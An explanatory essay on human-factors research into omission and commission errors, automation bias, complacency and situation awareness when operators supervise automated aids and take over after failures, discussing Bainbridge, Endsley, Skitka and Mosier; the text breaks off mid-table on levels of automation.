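# Omission errors, commission errors and the return to manual control after automation fails: what situation awareness explains

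## The two errors, the return to manual control, and situation awareness

Machines now do much of the work that people once did by hand in aircraft, power stations, ships, cars and hospitals, while a person supervises. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have described two errors typical of this arrangement. In an omission error, the person fails to respond to a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong automated recommendation, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. When the automation stops working and the person has to do the task alone, they are often slower or less accurate than people who had less help. Researchers call this loss a return-to-manual decrement. One influential theory holds that automation causes both errors and the decrement by weakening the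 person's situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on.

Bainbridge (1983) gave an early statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial process control. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the rest, which usually means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly placed to do either. She cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention beyond about half an hour when watching a source where little happens. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. She also pointed out that manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use, and that an operator taking over needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators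 who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act within seconds of a failure has not had that time.

In her paper, she argues from earlier studies and plant examples and reports no experiment of her own. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her central point that more depends on the operator as control systems become more advanced, and that an unskilled person monitoring the system would not know what to look for.

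### An operator and a diagnostic aid

A hypothetical operator in a chemical plant monitors a reactor vessel cooled by circulating water. Her panel has gauges for the flow of the water, the level in its supply tank and the temperature of the vessel. A diagnostic aid reads its own sensors. When it detects a fault, it displays the name of the fault and a remedy, which the operator carries out.

The cooling pump starts to wear out, and the flow gauge sinks for ten minutes while the aid displays nothing. The operator has got used to waiting for the aid, so she does not look at the gauge and makes an omission error by failing to act. A week later, the aid displays "leak" and recommends closing off the water supply, but the actual fault is a valve jammed half shut. The operator makes a commission error by closing off the supply, even though the tank level, which a leak would lower, has not moved.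 The vessel heats up faster. A month later, the aid crashes just as another fault begins, and the operator has to return to manual control and work out from the gauges what is wrong.

In each of the first two episodes, both the machine and the operator made a mistake, and it helps to count these mistakes separately. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes the false negatives and false positives of a computer tool from those of the person and tool together. The aid's failure to detect the worn pump is a false negative of the tool. If the operator had glanced at the flow gauge and called for a repair, the aid would still have missed the fault, but she would not have made an omission error. Likewise, the aid's false diagnosis of a leak leads to a commission error only if she acts on it.

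Counting this way also means dividing omission errors by the number of chances to make one. Suppose the aid misses 5 faults in 100 and the operator catches 3 of the 5. Her two omission errors are 2 per cent of all faults but 40 per cent of the occasions on which she could have made one. Experimenters need the second figure, and to get it they usually have to make the aid fail on purpose. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on laboratory flight tasks, Skitka describes a session of 100 events in which the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

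The word "because" in the definition of an omission error needs care too. People overlook sinking gauges when there is no aid in the room, so a single miss cannot establish that the aid caused it. Skitka gave the same six unreported events to a second group that had no aid at all, and the gap between the two groups is the part one can put down to automation. Any response to an event, right or wrong, counted as a sign that the participant had noticed it. Commission errors allow no comparison of quite this kind, as Skitka points out, since a person without an aid has no directive to follow. (A person without an aid can still misread the gauges and close off the water unprompted. Anyone who wants to know how much harm the wrong advice did needs that rate as well.)

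Both definitions assume that the operator could have known better. Skitka told participants who had the aid that their instruments were always accurate but the aid was not, so they had clear reason to trust the instruments when the two disagreed. If the only flow gauge in the plant is broken and no other reading shows the fault, it makes little sense to say that the operator made an omission error.

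Alberdi and colleagues connect the two errors to the psychologist Joachim Meyer's terms "compliance" and "reliance". Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means not acting because no warning has come. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors. When the aid is good, compliance and reliance usually give the right result.

Engineers also use "omission" in an older, more general sense. In a note on human error last updated in 2021, Vatn uses it for a prescribed activity that a person does not carry out, and contrasts this with a failure of execution, where the person acts in the wrong order, at the wrong time or without enough precision. Analysts of nuclear plant safety have called mistakes such as operating the wrong control "errors of commission". An operator who skips a line of the start-up checklist has made an omission in the older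 sense even if no automation is involved. The two vocabularies can also give the same error opposite labels. If the aid displays "sensor fault, no action needed" while the pump is failing, and the operator accepts this and does nothing, she has omitted an action in the older sense but made a commission error in the newer one, because she followed wrong advice.

The tendencies behind these errors are called automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is checking an automated process less than its real reliability warrants. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, pair wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, whereas *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the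 experiments, attributes both kinds of error to automation bias. The broader use of "automation bias" is more convenient because it leaves "complacency" free to describe how often somebody checks.

Alberdi and colleagues report, however, that researchers do not agree on what "complacency" is or how to measure it. They cite Neville Moray's objection that using the term blames operators when the problem often lies in the tool. The definition needs a standard for how much checking is enough. If the aid misses one fault in ten thousand and the operator has other work to do, looking at the flow gauge twice an hour may be sensible, even though she will eventually miss a fault that the aid also missed.

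### Slower than whom?

Suppose that after the aid crashes, the operator takes 80 seconds (an invented figure) to identify the new fault. Whether that is a performance decrement depends on what it is compared with.

| Baseline | Time to identify the fault | Operator after the aid crashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same operator, before the plant had the aid | 90 s | 80 s | 10 s faster |
| Operators who have always worked manually | 60 s | 80 s | 20 s slower |
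| Operators whose aid only highlights abnormal gauges, after it too has failed | 80 s | 80 s | no difference |

The operator has improved on her own earlier work, but she was new to the plant then, and a year of general experience may have hidden any loss the aid caused. A before-and-after comparison can also show a loss unrelated to automation if the later fault is harder to diagnose or she is tired.

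Comparing her with a group that has worked manually for the same year controls for general experience and shows a gap of 20 seconds. But that group has also spent the year diagnosing faults, and she has not. The gap may come partly from her lack of practice and partly from a poor understanding of the plant's state at the moment of the crash, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

A designer can use the group with the simpler aid to learn which of two products leaves people better prepared for a failure. If the two aided groups do not differ, the aids could both be harmless or equally harmful. Here both aided groups are slower than the manual group, which took 60 seconds, but a study that compared only the two aids would have missed this.

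Accuracy matters as well as speed, since an operator who responds in 60 seconds but is wrong twice as often has also performed worse. The point at which timing starts also matters. Researchers use "out-of-the-loop problem" for the reduced ability of operators of automated systems to notice a failure and take over. A response time measured from the failure includes the time taken to notice it. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) simulated the computer control that holds a ship or platform in position at sea, and a loud alarm signalled when participants had to act. A response time measured from that alarm doesn't show whether they would have noticed the problem by themselves.

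### Situation awareness and how to measure it

The theory of situation awareness is mostly the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, who defined the term in 1988. Her definition has three levels. At Level 1, a person perceives the relevant elements of the surroundings. The plant operator sees that the flow is low and the tank level is steady. At Level 2, the person understands what these elements mean. The operator recognizes that low flow with a steady tank level points to a blockage and rules out a leak. At Level 3, the person projects what will happen next. The operator expects the vessel to reach its temperature limit in about six minutes unless she acts.

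A person can have a lower level of situation awareness without the levels above it. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. In her reading, the pilots knew their altitude but gave no indication of knowing how close they were to the terrain. Level 1 can fail even when a person is looking at the right instrument. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of making operators keep a log to hold their attention, and remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

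Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, treats attention and working memory as the main limits on how much of a situation anyone can take in. In her model, awareness, decisions and performance are separate steps, each feeding into the next. An operator might understand the blockage perfectly and still choose a bad remedy, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck. This separation makes the theory testable if researchers can measure awareness without inferring it from performance.

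Endsley's answer was the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Her chapter in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995) explains how to run it. The researcher first works out everything an operator needs to know to do the job, then turns this into questions at all three levels of situation awareness. For the plant operator, the questions might cover the present flow, whether the tank is draining, and how long until the vessel reaches its limit. During the trial, the simulation freezes at a random moment and the displays go blank. The participant quickly answers a random selection of the questions, guessing where necessary, and the simulation resumes. Participants practise with three to five of these freezes beforehand.

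The researcher compares the answers with what the simulator recorded when the simulation froze, or with an expert's judgement if the question concerns meaning or the future. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for an aircraft's ground speed, and a blank counts as wrong. The freezes need to come at random times, because when they coincided with particular events in earlier studies, participants worked out the pattern and could prepare. Participants who know which subject the questions will cover can also shift their attention to it, gaining awareness of that subject at the expense of others.

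Freezing a simulation to question people might change how they work. To check, Endsley had six former military fighter pilots fly 90 simulated air-combat missions. In a third of the missions the pilots knew there would be no freeze, in a third they expected one that never came, and in a third they expected one and got it. The numbers of enemy aircraft shot down and own aircraft lost did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .86 and p = .22). This is reassuring, but with only six pilots and two coarse measures, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

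Two other limits matter particularly for automation. SAGAT scores what people can report with the displays hidden, so an operator who remembers few numbers but knows exactly which gauge to look at will score badly. Also, because the freezes are random and each question needs roughly 30 to 60 samples per design tested, the score describes typical awareness under that design and provides little evidence of what one operator knew in the seconds before one failure.

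### How much automation

Automation can provide very different amounts of help. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages that a machine can take over. In information acquisition, the plant's aid would gather readings and highlight the abnormal ones. In information analysis, it would combine them into a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. In action selection, it would recommend or choose a remedy, and in action implementation, it would open the bypass itself. The invented aid covers the first three stages and leaves the fourth to the operator.

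Each stage can also be automated to a greater or lesser extent. In action selection, for example, an aid might list several remedies, recommend one, or carry one out unless the operator vetoes it. A system has a higher degree of automation if it automates more stages, later stages, or the same stages more fully. This definition provides a ranking but no units, so nobody can say that one aid is twice as automated as another. Some pairs can't even be ranked without an arbitrary decision about how much weight to give each stage. An aid that does all the information gathering and nothing else, for instance, has no clear rank relative to one that does a little gathering and a little action selection.

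The stage of a task that an aid automates affects which errors are possible. An aid that only highlights gauges can miss an important one, but it cannot recommend closing the wrong valve. When an aid that chose remedies shuts down, the operator has to choose them herself, which she may not have done for months.

### The explanation as a chain

The situation-awareness explanation is that automation changes what the operator attends to, so she perceives, understands or anticipates less, and therefore makes omission and commission errors and is slow or inaccurate when she has to take over. Endsley's talk names several ways automation can lower awareness, including weaker monitoring, altered feedback and the shift from active to passive processing. Each step in this explanation could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

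To test the first link, a researcher has to observe attention directly, for instance by tracking people's eyes or recording which displays they open, and compare people doing the same task with and without the automation. A researcher can't infer where people were looking from the fact that they performed worse.

Establishing the second link requires a separate measure of awareness, such as SAGAT, that shows lower scores under automation before anything has gone wrong. If a researcher treats the operator's failure to notice the worn pump as proof of low awareness and then uses low awareness to explain that failure, the explanation is circular. The physician and aviation researcher Charles Billings warned of this in his commentary in Garland and Endsley's volume.

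The third link is the hardest to establish, because automation may lower awareness and slow recovery by separate routes. Stronger evidence would be that, among people using the same automation, those with lower awareness make more errors, or that restoring awareness reduces the loss. The experiment by van der Kleij and colleagues is of the second type. Twenty-two novices monitored the simulated vessel, with and without an interruption, and with and without a tool that marked which readings had changed. The tool helped them recover awareness after an interruption, but raised their workload when there was none. So designers can work on awareness directly, though an interruption reduced it here, and automation may reduce it differently.

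The rival explanations predict different patterns. Suppose the aid falsely diagnoses a leak, and a researcher freezes the simulation just before the operator closes off the water. If she does not know that the tank level is steady, low awareness could explain her error, but so could the simpler explanation that her attention was elsewhere. If she knows the level is steady and understands what that means, but closes off the water anyway, then her awareness was intact and she gave the aid's advice more weight than her own evidence. Skitka designed scenario studies around this distinction to find out whether people who follow wrong advice never look for other information or see it and discount it.

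Lost skill is the most awkward competing explanation for poor performance after the return to manual control, because the founders of the field treat it and lost situation awareness as joint causes. Bainbridge lists fading skill alongside the missing picture of the plant, and Endsley, in her talk, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into loss of skills and loss of situation awareness. But the two should behave differently over time. An operator who lacks only the current picture can regain it by studying the gauges for a while, as Bainbridge's manual operators did before their shifts. If she has forgotten how to diagnose a blocked valve, studying the gauges will help much less, and she will still be slow at the next failure unless she has practised in between.

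## The flight-simulator experiments that first counted omission and commission errors

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, half of them with an automated aid and half with instruments only.

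In her report to NASA, Skitka describes a screen divided into four quarters. In one, participants used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a constantly moving circle, and this took more of their attention than any other task. The second showed a map on which the aircraft moved past red and blue triangles, and participants pressed one button for red triangles and another for blue. The third held four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, participants had ten seconds to press its button, but when three went red together they pressed a single reset button instead. In the last quarter, the aid showed one group a message for each event with the action to take. The other group got no messages and had to spot every event on the map and gauges.

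The aid failed to announce six of the session's 100 events: two triangles, two single-gauge events and two triple-gauge events. It gave a wrong instruction on six others, and each time the gauges or the map contradicted it. For instance, it might call for a single gauge's button when three gauges were red and the reset button was correct. Looking at another part of the same screen would have revealed the error. Everyone in the aided group correctly recalled afterwards that the gauges and map were always accurate.

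### What the aid gave and what it cost

Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41 per cent. Participants without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it 3.92 times out of six, or 65 per cent of the time. Only one person in the aided group never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly half the group followed five or six of them. (In her discussion Skitka gives the aided group 65 per cent accuracy on the unannounced events. Her own mean implies 59 per cent, so the 65 is probably a slip.)

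The aid still improved the total score:

| Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct message | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events with no message | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report the "about 6". It comes from subtracting the unaided group's other scores from its total, so it is approximate, but it supplies the missing baseline for commission errors. People who saw no wrong instruction hardly ever erred on those events, so the instruction accounts for nearly all of the 65 per cent.

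The unaided group missed the six critical events only 3 per cent of the time, yet responded correctly to only 82 per cent of the ordinary events. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing an event, and the six critical events may also have been easier than average. But both groups faced the same six events, and the gap between the groups' miss rates is very large.

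The table also allows a rough estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help. With this aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, an aid that went wrong on roughly one event in five would have done as much harm as good. This assumes that people would have kept using the aid in the same way, but they might well have started checking it.

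Too much trust in the aid does not seem to explain the errors. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, but its users put the figure at 81 per cent on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. They expected more failures than occurred and still didn't check enough to catch them. They also didn't obviously put the spare attention to good use, because they tracked the moving circle no better than the unaided group. Both groups rated the work as equally difficult.

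Skitka correlated the errors with answers to a questionnaire that the 39 participants completed after the flights. Those who agreed that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Because they answered after flying, some may have been describing what they had just done.

Skitka seems to have misread another correlation in the report. She writes that participants who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she finds this contradictory. But her table correlates errors with participants' estimates of how often the aid had failed, and those correlations are negative. If the labels are right, people who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. One would expect this, either because suspicion made them check or because checking showed them the failures.

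### Professional pilots and a false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots rather than students, who have little at stake and no training to rely on. The pilots normally flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In the experiment, they flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

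Aviation Today describes one event from the group's trials, in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The engine-monitoring system displayed a false fire warning. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had been reminded while preparing for the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

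So the pilots knew the rule and broke it, possibly without realizing it. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been present. A pilot who believes he saw other signs of fire would think he had followed the rule.

It is hard to say whether this supports the situation-awareness theory. The pilots may have had a false picture of the aircraft at the time because they filled in readings they had not taken with what they expected to see. That would be a failure of awareness in Endsley's sense, starting at Level 1. Or they may have acted on the warning alone and put together a better-sounding story when asked. An interview after the flight can't distinguish the two, but researchers might be able to do so by freezing the simulator just before the pilot shuts down the engine and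 asking what the other indicators show.

### Accountability, crews and training

If people check less because they feel the machine has taken over responsibility, making them accountable for their decisions should lead them to check more. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on the pilots, but it had no significant effect on performance. In a further analysis, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same pattern in samples of students and pilots.

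The second result is much weaker evidence than the first, because careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments without the feeling causing the checking. The experimenters' attempt to create accountability failed with the pilots, so an airline has little reason from these results to expect that a memo telling pilots they are accountable would do better.

A second crew member is the usual safeguard in a cockpit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this safeguard by comparing students working alone with students working in pairs on the same kind of simulator. According to Skitka's NASA report, 48 people worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" watched for events and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for other duties. Both were responsible for monitoring.

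Pairs did no better than people working alone. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If one person misses 31 per cent of events, two people watching independently should both miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The real pairs missed events far more often than that.

Skitka had anticipated this possibility from research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when other people share a task. She cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone. But the co-pilots also had a page of arithmetic to do, and some may have missed gauges because they were looking at it, which would produce the same result as social loafing.

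The experimenters also tested three kinds of training. They told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, to the rest. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The explanation reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among participants told only that they could verify, but it did not reduce omission errors. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt significantly reduced either type of error.

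Training reduced only the commission errors, but the two kinds of error may still share a cause. A wrong instruction gives a wary person something to check, whereas an unannounced event gives no signal to look. Someone could therefore resolve to be more careful and succeed only when a message appeared. Even after the training, participants followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

### Whether people looked

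None of these results shows whether people who followed wrong advice had looked at the gauges first. Skitka's scenario studies addressed this by removing the need to look. Across three studies, 200 students read about a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed. In the first, the computer indicated that engine 1 of an aircraft was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students repeatedly chose which engine to shut down as the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges changed. The other scenarios involved an overheating car and a nuclear reactor.

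Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average scores were 0.01 for the aircraft story, −0.01 for the car story and 0.04 for the reactor story. In the aircraft story, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people do not discount gauges once they have read them, and that participants in the simulator must not have read the gauges before acting.

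This is reasonable but indirect. The stories left out the joystick, the time limit and the hour or so of experience with an aid that was usually right, and any of these might affect how much weight people give a gauge. An average near zero can also hide opposite preferences. In the aircraft study, the scores clustered at −0.33 and +0.33, so some students favoured the computer and roughly as many favoured the gauges.

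In the car and reactor stories, one source called for action and the other did not, and students tended to follow the one that called for action. In the reactor story, the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the flight simulator, the aid's wrong instructions always called for some action, while the gauges usually implied a different action or none. Some of the apparent deference to the aid may therefore have been a preference for acting, and fewer people might have followed a wrong instruction to do nothing.

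Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment on in-flight icing shows that failing to look does not explain every error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) summarize it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Pilots had to deal with ice building up on either the wing or the tailplane. They needed to know which, because recovering from a wing stall and from a tailplane stall require opposite movements of the control column. Some pilots had no aid, some had an aid that identified where the ice was, and others had one that also recommended what to do.

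Both aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions and responses when their information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance dropped more from correct to incorrect information with the aid that recommended actions (action selection, in the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) than with the one that stopped at information analysis.

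Unlike a gauge in the corner of a screen, which is easy to ignore, a shudder in the controls reaches pilots whether or not they look for it, so "they never checked" describes these pilots poorly. They may not have noticed the shudder, or they may have noticed it without knowing what it meant, which would be a failure at Level 2 of situation awareness. They may also have understood it but trusted the aid more.

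### Mental shortcut or lost awareness

Skitka and Mosier attribute the errors to a mental shortcut in which people use the aid's output as what Mosier and colleagues call a "heuristic replacement" for looking and thinking. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and is usually right. Following the aid's messages was a very good rule in the simulator because it worked 94 per cent of the time and took no extra effort.

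Skitka told Aviation Today that this comes from people's liking for shortcuts, and the article adds three social reasons. People may loaf when they share a task with a computer, as they do with human teammates. They may also feel less responsible for a shared task, or treat the computer as an authority that knows better. The correlation between errors and offloaded responsibility fits the first two reasons, but it also fits plain laziness. Deference to the computer has less support, because participants underestimated the aid and, in the stories, did not prefer it to equally reliable gauges.

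The situation-awareness theory is compatible with the idea of a shortcut, because a person who takes the shortcut stops reading the gauges and so loses track of what they show. Skitka herself writes that decreased situational awareness and vigilance are at the core of both kinds of error. The disagreement is over whether awareness explains anything beyond the shortcut. If people skip the gauges and act on the message, the skipped check can explain every error in the simulator, and "low awareness" may just be another name for it. Skitka did not measure awareness separately in her experiments, so her conclusion is an interpretation of the error counts.

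The simplest way to test whether poor awareness explains the extra omission errors would be to stop the simulator at ordinary moments, when the aid is working properly, and ask participants which gauge is closest to its red zone. If people with the aid know this as well as people without it, poor awareness cannot account for the extra errors. This is possible because a participant could see a gauge go red, wait for the aid's message to confirm it, and still be waiting when the ten seconds ran out. Skitka scored that as a miss, just as if the participant had never seen the gauge.

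For commission errors, freezing the simulation just before the response would identify the participants who knew the true reading and followed the aid anyway, whether out of deference or a preference for action. Participants who did not know it could have lost awareness or simply taken the shortcut. To separate these two explanations, an experiment would need to change awareness without changing the temptation to take the shortcut, for instance by making the contrary reading impossible to overlook while keeping the joystick, the clock and the usually reliable aid. If the errors then disappeared, loss of awareness would be part of the explanation. Eye-tracking alone would not be enough, since later work with a simulated life-support system found that people can look at contrary data without taking it in.

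Alberdi and colleagues warn that calling such behaviour "over-reliance" encourages managers to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. The crew experiment partly supports this, because even the training that helped did not reduce omission errors.

### Complacency, and the difference between silence and an alarm

Omission errors resemble the missed faults in older experiments on complacency. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers track a target and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers also had to catch any fault the routine missed. They caught far fewer when the routine's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The problem disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*,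 a review of a wider set of studies, also concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete for attention. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

Skitka's simulator met both conditions, a demanding joystick task and an aid whose reliability stayed constant, so her omission errors look like the same phenomenon. Her comparison with a group that never used the aid shows how much the aid harmed performance, while Parasuraman and his colleagues varied the aid's behaviour and the workload to show when that harm arises. Their results also favour an explanation based on where people direct their attention, since having less to do was enough to restore performance.

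Complacency means checking too little, but both teams counted missed events, which don't show how much checking would have been enough. A gauge in Skitka's simulator stayed red for ten seconds, so a participant had to look at the gauges about every ten seconds to be sure of catching every unannounced gauge event. There were six unannounced events of all kinds in 67 minutes, or about one every eleven minutes. A participant who decided that checking so often was a poor use of attention would make omission errors. That decision would not obviously be foolish in the simulator, though it would be in a real cockpit if the missed event were a fire.

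Researchers still do not always separate the two errors. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This definition describes commission errors well but omission errors poorly. A new experiment gives a good reason to separate them. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 participants monitor simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms.

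Earlier researchers had found that misses and false alarms affect people differently, but this might have been only because false alarms are harder to overlook. Jackson and colleagues therefore made the two kinds of fault equally noticeable. Both reduced participants' trust by a similar amount, but they affected behaviour differently. Participants complied with alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on the absence of an alarm more often when it was prone to false alarms. In both cases, they relied more on the kind of output that was less likely to be wrong.

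General deference to machines cannot explain this pattern, and neither can overall trust, which was about the same for both aids. People seem to have judged separately how much to rely on an aid's messages and how much to rely on its silence. An operator might therefore be unlikely to make one of the two errors but very likely to make the other, depending on where the designer set the alarm threshold.

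## Endsley's experiments on taking over after a failure

Skitka and her colleagues counted errors but did not measure awareness. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) measured it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, which reports an experiment on what happens when an automated decision aid fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem and proposes an answer.

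Endsley and Kiris varied how much an expert system contributed to choosing a route. In the first condition, participants chose with no help. In the second, called decision support, the system recommended a route and the participant chose. In the third, the system chose but needed the participant's consent, and in the fourth, it went ahead unless the participant vetoed its choice. In the fifth, the system decided everything and the participant watched. Then the system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

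Endsley and Kiris used SAGAT, the freeze-and-question technique, to measure awareness. People who had worked with the expert system knew the basic facts (Level 1) about as well as people who had worked manually. They did worse on questions about what those facts meant (Level 2). After the failure, low awareness was associated with slower decisions.

An invented example shows how someone can keep Level 1 and lose Level 2. A driver sees that one route is 12 miles long with heavy traffic and another is 15 miles long with light traffic. If she has to choose, she works out that the longer route is quicker. If the system chooses for her, she may remember all four facts perfectly without working that out. When the system fails, she has to start from the raw figures, while a driver who has been choosing her own routes already has a view of which roads are worth taking.

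Endsley and Kiris concluded that the amount of control a person kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. The loss may not have increased steadily with the level of automation, however. According to one later account of the experiment, it was greatest in the middle of the scale, where participants approved the system's choice. If that is right, asking for a person's consent to keep them involved may do little good. They can approve a route without comparing it with others, and approving may feel enough like deciding that they don't notice they have skipped the comparison.

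### Three routes from automation to lower awareness

In her talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to three separate causes: poorer monitoring, a shift from active to passive processing, and changed feedback. Each should produce a different pattern in the data.

Poorer monitoring includes both vigilance problems and complacency. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) describe a vigilance problem as a failure to attend to critical events, usually after prolonged watching, and trace complacency to too much trust in very reliable automation. In both cases, the operator looks less often and does not know when a reading has changed between looks. The loss of situation awareness starts at Level 1, and everything she infers from the old reading is wrong too.

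One of their examples is the Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly, and the system that should have warned them failed. This is a clear omission error but a poor example of returning to manual control, because setting the flaps had always been the crew's job and the automation only checked that they had done it.

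An operator can become a passive information processor without ever looking away. Kaber and Endsley define a passive information processor as an operator who follows what another controller, human or machine, does and accepts or rejects it. An active controller also has to plan, choose a response and carry it out. This requires her to relate the readings to each other and to her goals, which is partly how she comes to understand the situation. If she no longer does this work, she can still read every gauge correctly, and her loss of situation awareness then starts at Level 2.

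Automation can change the feedback an operator receives by removing a cue or hiding it. Kaber and Endsley mention a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. They give the airline as Air China and the year as 1989, but the description fits the China Airlines accident of February 1985. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side and would have had to correct for it more and more. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered. Even an alert pilot with a strong sense of responsibility could miss a cue that the automation had hidden, though in this case the instruments would have shown the aircraft rolling.

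These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is poor monitoring, shorter watches or fewer competing tasks should help. If it is passive processing, those changes won't help much, and the operator needs to make some of the decisions again. If it is missing feedback, the designer can add the missing cue to the display without changing the automation.

Endsley and Kiris favoured passive processing because of their SAGAT scores. If participants had stopped watching the display, they should have lost the basic facts first, but they hadn't. Choosing a route on a computer also involves no control forces or engine noise for the automation to hide, so changed feedback is an unlikely explanation.

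This argument works by elimination, but the experimenters varied who made the decision, and that changes several things at once, including how much effort a sensible person would spend. A participant who expects the system to choose well has no reason to work out which route is quicker, even if she could do so while watching. That would be the mental shortcut in Skitka and Mosier's explanation, and it would produce the same good scores on the facts and poor scores on their meaning. An experimenter could test between the two explanations by paying participants for understanding the routes while the system goes on choosing. Extra effort should close the gap if participants had only been saving themselves work, but some of the gap should remain, however hard they try, if people learn less by watching than by doing.

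The result also does not rule out poor monitoring as a cause of lost situation awareness in other settings. Making route decisions in a short session demands little vigilance. An operator in the sixth hour of a night shift might well lose Level 1 awareness too.

### Ten levels and a screen of moving boxes

Endsley and David Kaber, an industrial engineer, then divided automation more finely, into ten levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes the scheme and an experiment with thirty participants. The 1997 paper in *Process Safety Progress* evidently reports the same experiment, since the scheme, task and number of participants all match, and it gives more detail about the results.

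The scheme splits a job into four functions: monitoring (scanning the displays), generating (drawing up options), selecting (picking one) and implementing (carrying it out). Each level assigns every function to a person, a computer or both together. The last column gives the two results that matter most here.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
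| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human | |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both | |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer | Worst recovery |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both | |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer | |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer | Better understanding |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer | |
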